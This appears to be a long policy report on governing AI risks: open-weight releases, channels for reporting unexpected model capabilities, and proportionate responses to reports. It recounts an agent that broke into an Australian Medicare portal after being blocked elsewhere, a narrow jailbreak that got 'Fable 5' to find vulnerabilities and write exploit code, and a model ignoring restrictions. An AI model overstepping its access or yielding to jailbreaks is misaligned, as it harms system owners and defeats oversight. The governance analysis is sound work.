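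A developer can also filter the training data. If the developer leaves out detailed material on dangerous viruses, the model never learns it, so no one can unlock it later. A determined user could still supply the missing material, but would have to know what to look for and find it first. Filtering is less suitable for preventing hacking, because learning to repair code also teaches a model much of what an attacker needs.

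Publishing the weights in stages gives other people time to prepare. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model with vetted security partners and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to fix one serious flaw, but not to update the computers in every hospital. The American assessment came out on 17 September, and Anthropic's and Irregular's followed, so most of the outside findings became public after the planned release date.

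Hugging Face and other hosting platforms can remove a model, ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, or attach a warning. These measures stop casual users and may slow the spread if a platform acts within hours. Platforms can't delete copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can upload it somewhere else.

Cloud providers have more control over how the largest models are used. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, roughly the combined memory of 24 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent computers to run it, and the provider can check who they are and close accounts used to attack other networks. But the provider can't monitor everything its customers do without breaking their confidentiality, and a criminal gang can use a stolen account or buy its own machines. The provider's control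 also weakens with time. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year or less before.

Governments can punish people who misuse a model and hold companies responsible for how they deploy it, but such laws have little effect on an anonymous attacker abroad. Governments can also regulate developers who release models, but only those within their reach, and existing rules leave gaps. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework so far doesn't cover open-source models, and cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

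### When an institution runs its own copy

An employer or army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers takes over most of the control the developer gave up. It can decide who uses the model, log its use, keep it on a fixed version and shut it down.

The Chinese military has reportedly used DeepSeek's models in hospitals and soldier training. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from an Indian defence institute, relays a suggestion that these are low-risk settings for experiments before use in combat. Using a model to arrange hospital staff rotas is low-risk, but using it to recommend doses is not. Militaries also adapt foreign models. Researchers from institutions including China's Academy of Military Science used an early version of Meta's Llama to build an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account, because they could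 run the downloaded model themselves.

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model also takes on the developer's safety work. A hospital that trains a model further on its own records should repeat the safety tests afterwards. It can also add a separate filter, such as Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. GLM-5.3 would have failed such a test, though an employer could still use it in a sandbox whose limits hold even when the model ignores instructions.

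An official copy of a model also gives staff less reason to run their own on a laptop, where its use would not appear in network logs. A shared internal copy is easier to monitor and update.

### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release don't want a few companies to decide who gets powerful tools. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai argued small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced cyber-defence tools too. A small firm that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can use GLM-5.3 without anyone's approval. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's system broke in. An organisation under attack may not have time to apply for access, and may not want to send its records to another AI company. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

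Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. He wants developers to keep dangerous capabilities closed. CFG proposes a less absolute version, in which a model's openness depends on how safe its developer can show it to be.

Someone has to set the threshold, and developers don't agree on where it lies. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general tests. General ability isn't the same as skill with weapons, but the case shows that one company's caution may achieve little when another is willing to release its model. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, is at its worst with open weights because nobody can reverse a release.

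A middle position is to ask how much a release adds to what people can already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, even without models like Mythos, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find. If a new open-weight model only repeats what a search engine or an older model offers, withholding it deprives honest users of some benefit and hardly hinders criminals.

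GLM-5.3 adds no ability that Mythos 5 lacks, but criminals can't freely use Mythos 5. The fairer comparison is with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 did more than twice as well as that model at writing attacks. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a model criminals can run in private matters more than a stronger one supervised by its developer.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each new open-weight model makes attackers 10 percent more effective than the last, and everyone accepts each increase. After eight releases, attackers are more than twice as effective. Evaluators can detect this buildup by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its predecessor. They should also compare costs. In AISI's tests, one long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far in the attack.

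Judging added risk in this way seems the most reasonable approach for most models, with a firm limit on abilities that could be used to kill large numbers of people. The evaluators must be independent of both open and closed developers, since each side profits from a different answer.

### What controlling closed models still achieves

If an open-weight model will be able to do the same thing in six months, the value of restricting a closed model depends on what people can do before then.

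Defenders can do a lot to prevent hacking before attackers get equally capable models, because a fix is permanent. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the software's owners could fix 400 a week, they would need about 25 weeks to fix them all, so a six-month lag would be just long enough. With a four-month lag, about 3,000 would still be open when attackers got a similar model. Defenders therefore gain as much from faster fixes as from a longer lag. Epoch's Firefox attacks suggest starting with the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which could be shortened.

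A head start helps defenders less against biological weapons, because immunity to a new virus cannot be sent out like a software update. Governments could use the time to improve screening of DNA orders or stockpile protective equipment, but these measures take years. Restricting closed models would mostly postpone the danger, so it makes little sense without a similar limit on open ones. The case for filtering training data and withholding weights is strongest for biological risks.

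Restricting the newest closed models probably does little to prevent ordinary fraud, even in the short run. Older open-weight models that can write a convincing fake invoice are already on people's computers. Banks that check new account details will stop more of this fraud than a developer that limits access to its latest model.

Accidents are different because users don't want them, so nobody would switch to an open-weight model to cause one. If a developer makes its hosted agent ask before deleting email, nearly all its users benefit, no matter how many agents without this safeguard people could download instead.

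## Setting up a channel for reporting unexpected capabilities

A developer that hosts its own model can correct a fault for every user at once, but first somebody has to report it. Similarly, an employer can't warn staff about a danger or pass on a good idea if only one clerk knows about it.

### Discoveries that began with users

In the summer of 2020, some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, noticed that characters in the game got more sums right when asked to explain each step. They posted examples on 4chan and Twitter. Researchers already knew that training a model on worked solutions helped, but the players got better answers just by changing how they asked.

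About eighteen months later, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the idea systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put a few worked examples before each question, and the share of school maths problems that Google's largest model solved rose from 18 to 57 percent. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" could be enough, raising a model's score on another arithmetic test from 18 to 79 percent. Developers now train models to reason this way even when users don't ask them to.

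Users surprised people again in autumn 2026, this time by using AI to break old ciphers. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which different specialists normally do, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. He spent some evenings going over the result, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo says people have used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

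OpenAI may well have known that its model could break codes, so the ciphers are a weaker example of an unexpected capability than the arithmetic. But OpenAI probably hadn't tested the model on a letter reprinted in a 1969 French army journal. Users bring problems that a developer wouldn't think of, and some users know experts who can check the answers.

### Where a report can go now

Suppose a payroll clerk pastes comments from an anonymous staff survey into the company chatbot and asks for a summary. The chatbot adds that her colleague Tom probably wrote one of them, and it is right. She didn't know a chatbot could recognise people by their writing. Who should she report this to?

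Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Developers, security bodies and incident databases run them, and four accept reports about only one company's products. Only three let people stay anonymous. Nine offer a way to make a problem public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms also vary greatly in length, as these examples show:

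| Form | Covers | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form, on Bugcrowd | OpenAI | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's security form, on HackerOne | Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
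| FLARE-AI, the new form | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and identified five problems. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels. The channels cover different kinds of problem and categorise them under different names, so people can't easily tell whether their problem belongs in a particular channel. Most forms collect the model's name but not its version or whether the person reached it through a website or another company's product. Developers need those details to fix the fault.

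Fourth, developers seem to share few reports with competitors, so someone who finds a trick that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms. Finally, few of the reporting systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, although possessing the evidence may be a crime.

FLARE-AI uses a single form to address these problems. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the normal process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact. The answers to the other two determine which questions appear next. People filing a report can skip most of these, choose "unknown" if they can't identify the model, and leave out their contact details.

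The software then turns her answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, so she can download the file and keep it to herself, or send it to several recipients at once. If she named a particular model, the software suggests its developer and suitable security agencies and incident databases.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They pointed out unclear terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. The tests show that specialists can complete the form, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Most of the organisations they consulted were North American or European. The form doesn't replace the reports that some laws require companies to file.

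### Abilities that break no rule

The clerk could report her discovery through FLARE-AI because a manager could use the chatbot to find out who had criticised him, and FLARE-AI's definition of a flaw includes breaches of unwritten policies. But suppose she also discovers that the chatbot can read the firm's handwritten pension ledgers from the 1950s, which the firm was about to pay specialists to transcribe. This has harmed nobody and breaks no policy, and the nearest category on the form is "hazard", so she would probably tell a colleague rather than report it.

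A form that covers only flaws therefore misses users' useful discoveries. It can also miss dangerous abilities that don't look dangerous yet. The AI Dungeon players had found a way to make a character better at sums, but they had no reason to think that the same method would improve a model's work on harder problems, including ones that a developer might worry about. An employer's form should let users report anything that surprised them, and the centre should decide whether it is good or bad.

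*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting the most serious unexpected capabilities. It covers those that could threaten security or public health, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, though defenders may be able to use some of them too. The system is based on coordinated disclosure in computer security, where people who find a problem tell those who can fix it before they tell the public.

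Under the proposal, whoever finds such an ability reports it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular kind of risk. Suppose a developer discovers before release that its model can attack the software that runs power stations. The coordinator would bring in the relevant agencies, which could use the model to find and fix the vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them. If the report concerned a new biological danger, governments would have time to prepare countermeasures.

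Ordinary users have no clear way to report through this system. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up a way for independent researchers to report dangerous abilities. A hobbyist could presumably use it, but none of their seven recommendations mentions ordinary users. They also warn that vague definitions could lead some companies to report everything for fear of liability and others to stay silent because they aren't sure the law would protect them.

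The government has adopted little of this. The proposal would have strengthened a reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The voluntary framework of 2026 covers only models that developers hand over before release, so it wouldn't cover capabilities that users discover later. FLARE-AI could send a report of such a discovery to a security agency, but it can't make anyone there responsible for acting on it.

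### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

American aviation has half a century of experience handling reports that people are afraid to make. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early because its crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

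In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report near misses, but many were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports in 1976 and began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

The system is confidential but not anonymous. A pilot puts her name and phone number on a separate strip so that a NASA analyst can call her with questions. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp as proof that she filed the report, and keeps no record of her name. It removes any other identifying details before adding the report to a public database.

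She also gets limited immunity. The FAA won't use the report to punish her. If it learns of her mistake another way, she can still avoid a fine or suspension by showing that she filed a report within ten days, though the FAA may record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and she can't use it if the FAA has found her in violation in the previous five years.

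The system has collected more than two million reports, and recently it has received about 100,000 a year. NASA uses them to alert the FAA, airlines and manufacturers to hazards, and publishes lessons from them in a monthly bulletin. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved too, so nobody can tell how much these reports contributed. We also can't tell from the number of reports how often something goes wrong. If reports of a certain mistake double, pilots may be making it more often or may just be more willing to admit it. The system does show that large numbers of people will report their own mistakes if the body that receives the reports has no power to punish them and the body with that power has promised not to use it.

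### Protection and rewards

An employer can copy much of this. It could have an outside firm or a staff representative receive the reports and remove the names. Management would promise not to discipline anyone who breaks an AI rule and reports it in good faith within ten days. Like the FAA's promise, this one should hold even if the technology department later finds the same breach in its logs. It shouldn't cover someone who meant to steal data. The employer also can't promise that the AI tool's developer won't close the employee's account.

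Suppose the clerk had used her personal chatbot account, against company rules. With this promise, she could still report what it said about Tom without risking anything at work. Management can check whether staff believe the promise by counting how many reports reveal that the reporter broke a rule. If a firm of 5,000 gets 200 reports in a year and none reveals a broken rule, staff are probably reporting only what is safe to report.

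Accepting anonymous reports as well can help, because someone who distrusts the firm may otherwise report nothing. However, the firm can't contact an anonymous reporter with follow-up questions, and some people will use anonymity to settle scores. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional and explains why they help. The firm could also give each report a random reference number, which the reporter can use to check for questions without giving a name. In a team of four, the details of a report may still identify the reporter, so the firm shouldn't promise more anonymity than it can deliver.

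Paying for reports is common in computer security, where companies offer "bounties" for flaws. Longpre and colleagues note that many AI bounty programmes focus on traditional security flaws and that some are open only by invitation. Bounties can cover other problems, and Twitter once ran one for bias in how its software cropped photos. But bounties attract duplicates, because it takes little effort to change a few words of a known trick and submit it again. A public reward for finding the most dangerous abilities might also encourage thousands of people to look for them, when the developer would prefer that only vetted testers did.

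Most employers probably don't need to pay people for reports. Church solved his cipher for the satisfaction, and von Hippel's innovators often wanted recognition. The clerk may be happy if someone thanks her within a day and tells her a month later what the firm changed. If she hears nothing, she is unlikely to report the next surprise. A firm that saves $50,000 because she tried the chatbot on the pension ledgers should still give her a bonus.

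### What to ask and who should receive it

A short form gets more reports, but a long one makes each report easier to act on. Most of the clerk's answers can fit in a few lines:

- which tool she used, and how she opened it
- what she asked it to do
- what it did, and what she had expected
- whether it happened again when she tried
- who could benefit from it or be harmed by it

The employer's software can often add the date, the model's version and a link to the session automatically. These details help because the developer may change the model before anyone reads the report. People should also be able to answer "I don't know". Longpre and colleagues learned from academic researchers that harm to one person and harm to society need separate ratings. A chatbot that flatters its users may do each of them little harm, but the total harm could be serious if millions of people take its advice.

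AI models often give different answers to the same request, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a report just because the first attempt to reproduce the behaviour fails. If a behaviour appears in 1 of 20 attempts, a reviewer who tries ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The reviewer needs about 60 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Reviewers can automate these attempts if the request is harmless, but if it is dangerous, the developer should run them in a sandbox.

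Staff should have one place to send every report, because they can't be expected to know whether a surprise comes from the model or from the firm's own settings. Whoever reads the reports can then pass each one to someone who can act on it. The report about the pension ledgers goes to the head of the pensions team. The one about Tom goes to the developer and to whoever runs staff surveys, who can stop putting individual comments into the chatbot. Helicopter pilots had complained six months before the Black Hawk shootdown, but nobody fixed the problem in time.

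Sending a report of a dangerous ability to more people speeds up the response but also makes a leak more likely. If each of 12 recipients has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent. FLARE-AI makes it easy to send a report to dozens of organisations, which is useful when a flaw affects many companies' models and they can fix it quickly. But someone who finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model should tell the developer first and let a coordinator decide who else needs the details. A report that reaches only a few people can still have large consequences, as the one that led to Fable 5's withdrawal did.

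### Ninety-two days after the Medicare breach

A good report does little if it arrives late or nobody reads it. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models and had been assigned to research medical spending. When the agent couldn't get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

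Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show where the time went, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From the record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
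| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay happened because nobody noticed the breach. OpenAI recorded it only after a review covering billions of agent runs. Better monitoring might have caught it sooner, but a reporting channel couldn't have helped until someone knew about it.

The second delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already had the information. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42am, and staff didn't see it until their daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. They began to test the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. A phone call to the agency's security centre, which is staffed around the clock, could have saved several days.

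The email described a "security vulnerability", which may help to explain the last delay. Staff treated it as one and sensibly began repairs, but the more important news was that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, found that officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. A form with a question about what was surprising might have made this harder to overlook.

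The direct damage seems to have been small, but the weakness stayed open for nearly three months, and anyone else could have used it. Other governments also lost time they could have used to check their own websites for visits from similar agents. The Prime Minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

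### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to report AI incidents, or soon will:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide them | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest cases | With the postponed high-risk rules |
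| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law that requires incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These duties fall almost entirely on developers. Ordinary employers have to report only under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Once those rules apply, an employer that uses such a system must report any serious incident it notices. No user has to report anything, though SB 53 requires California to give the public a way to report critical incidents.

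Most of the duties also begin only after serious harm. In California, a critical incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, though the definition also includes some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal without injuring anyone probably doesn't qualify, and the clerk's discovery about Tom certainly doesn't.

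SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protection is for a developer's own employees whose job involves managing the most serious risks. It doesn't cover an engineer in another department who notices something, or a customer's payroll clerk.

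California may soon expand incident reporting, as Governor Newsom ordered officials in September to recommend ways to do so. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Australia's review recommends only that the government consider compulsory reports with deadlines, including reports of misaligned behaviour by AI systems, although *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (The Express Tribune, 2026) presents this as settled.

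When an agent enters a system without permission, its developer should have to tell the system's owner within a few days of finding out, even if the agent has done no damage. This would have removed most of the 29-day delay in the Medicare case. A broader duty to report every surprising ability would be a mistake, because users find new ones every day and officials would receive more reports than they could handle.

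### Estimating what nobody has reported

A firm can roughly estimate how many problems it is missing if it has two independent ways of finding them. It can't work this out from the number of reports alone, even if it receives many. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose staff report 60 different problems with AI tools in a year, and a team of testers finds 40. When the firm compares the lists, 12 problems are on both. Staff had therefore found 12 of the testers' 40, or 30 percent. If they also found 30 percent of all the problems that exist, the total is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general, if the two channels find *a* and *b* problems with *m* in common, the estimated total is

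*N* = *a* · *b* / *m* = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

Together the channels have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different problems, so about 112 of the estimated 200 remain unfound. Because only 12 problems turned up in both channels, chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 140 to 300.

The assumptions often fail. Some problems are much easier to notice than others, and both channels will tend to find the easy ones. Testers may also read the staff reports and look for the same faults. Either would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. With 24 problems in common instead of 12, the firm would estimate a total of only 100, with just 24 still unfound.

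The opposite error occurs when the channels cover different kinds of tool. If staff mostly report problems with chatbots while the testers work on coding agents, the lists might share only two problems, and the formula would give a total of 1,200. The firm should make a separate estimate for each kind and match the lists carefully, since "ignored my instruction" and "lost context after long session" may describe the same fault. If four such pairs described the same problem, the overlap would rise to 16 and the estimate would fall to 150.

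Both lists should cover the same version of the model, because an update between the two counts can remove old problems and add new ones. The estimate also gives every problem equal weight. The missing 112 could all be minor, or one could be an agent that breaks into government websites.

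## Responding to a report in proportion

Reports only help if somebody responds to them sensibly. OpenAI did too little when it emailed news of the Medicare breach to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A response can also be too large, as in June 2026, when a report about Anthropic's new model Fable 5 led to everyone losing access to the model about a day later.

### From the report to the reply

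Suppose the payroll clerk reports that the company chatbot correctly named Tom as the author of an anonymous survey comment. One correct guess could be luck, so the security officer first has to confirm that the chatbot can identify authors. She could ask ten volunteers to write two comments each and have the chatbot guess who wrote each one. Random guessing would get about 2 of the 20 right, so 12 correct guesses would be strong evidence that it can.

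She then judges how much harm the ability could cause. If managers have pasted three years of comments into the chatbot, thousands of people may have permanently lost their anonymity.

She also needs to know whether the ability is new. If the free chatbot on every manager's phone guesses just as well, blocking the company's chatbot will protect hardly anyone. Alerting the survey team and the developer would help more. After choosing a response, the officer tells the clerk what the firm found and what it did, even if it took no action.

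These steps can overlap. Before she finishes her tests, the officer should ask the survey team to hold back comments, because anonymity can't be restored once it is lost.

Developers need a more formal way to judge jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is at level 0 regardless of the others.

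That first score depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate level 0.

### Five sizes of response

The smallest response is a note to users. In October 2026, the team behind the programming language PHP warned of a flaw that affected only websites with an unusual set-up. It recommended turning off one feature and issued no emergency fix, according to The Hacker News (2026).

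A developer can also filter out requests that cause trouble. Filters catch honest requests too, so the developer should narrow them as it learns. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Users should also know when a filter has acted, so they can report mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for launching Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see.

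Larger responses limit some users, such as those with new accounts, or suspend one function, such as an agent's ability to delete files. The largest is to withdraw the whole tool. An organisation should normally choose the smallest response that would stop most of the harm.

It may have to act before it knows whether the report is right. Let *q* be the chance that the problem is as bad as feared, *H* the harm it would then do each day, and *C* the daily cost of a suspension. Suspending the tool during the investigation makes sense if

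*q* · *H* > *C*.

Suppose a serious jailbreak would let criminals do $200 million of damage a day, and a suspension would cost users and the developer $5 million a day. The developer should suspend the model if it thinks there is more than a 2.5 percent chance that the jailbreak is serious. If two days of tests lower its estimate to 1 percent, the expected harm falls to $2 million a day, and the developer should restore the model. Testing therefore has to continue during a suspension.

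### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

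Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, soon found a narrower one that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told the government on Thursday evening. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

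On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. At 5:21pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter included no explanation. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut out everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10pm.

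Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department let more than a hundred companies and some government agencies use Mythos 5 again (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. DW reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

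Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

The closest thing to an official explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Other departments hadn't reviewed it, and he said the rules didn't require them to. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily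 strong".

### Was it right to act first?

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up, organised an open letter against the order. More than 40 people had signed it by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos argued that other public models, including Chinese ones, could do everything Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. He said the order therefore took a tool away from defenders while attackers still had plenty of others.

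Anthropic's tests support him. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If so, Amazon's jailbreak would be at level 0 on Anthropic's scale. But Anthropic wrote that scale afterwards and had a clear interest in this result, so outside opinions count for more. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on international export controls, read the research (though Anthropic had given it to her) and called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

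Stamos also complained that Anthropic had no written standard to meet. When the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks thought any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

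Officials had a good case for acting first, whichever account is right. In April, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for a wide release. On Friday morning, officials couldn't rule out that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a wider one. It is easier to restore a model the following week than to recover a hospital's stolen records, which may be lost for good. Anthropic was also a poor judge of its own product, because it was earning money from Fable 5 and preparing to sell shares to the public.

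Waiting would also have made a withdrawal more disruptive. Few organisations depended on a model that was three days old, but Stamos thinks pulling Opus 4.8, which many companies had built into their systems, would have caused serious failures around the world.

This would justify a suspension of a few days, long enough for independent testers to try the same tasks on other models, but not one of two and a half weeks, unless the government had evidence it hasn't published. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis was unclear, and Anthropic said officials hadn't raised the suspicion with the company.

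### What smaller responses would have done

The government chose a moderate response, a limit on some users, but it became a full withdrawal because Anthropic had no way to apply the limit. Developers that want to be able to impose partial limits in an emergency need to build the controls for them beforehand.

| Response | What it could have prevented | What it would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Note to users | Almost nothing, since attackers would ignore it | Little, though it might have advertised the jailbreak |
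| New filter | Nearly all uses of Amazon's technique, once the filter was ready | More false alarms for programmers |
| Access for verified customers only | Most anonymous misuse | Everyone else would have had to wait |
| No security work on Fable 5 | Most of the feared attacks, if the filter recognised them | Defenders would have had to use a weaker model |
| Full withdrawal | All misuse of the two models, but not of others that could do the same | Everyone lost both models, including defenders with approved access |

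Suspending only security work seems best to me for the first weekend. Fable 5 already sent some security requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have sent a wider range of them there while it trained a new filter. Some attacks might still have got through, because Amazon's technique had fooled the safeguards that recognise such requests. But Fable 5's other users and the partners who had Mythos 5 could have carried on.

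Even the new filter may have been an excessive response. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged one more coding request in 200, and programmers sent 10 million a day, it would interrupt honest work 50,000 times a day to block something that other models also do. The developer should check after a month whether such a filter is still worth keeping.

### When news gets out before the fix

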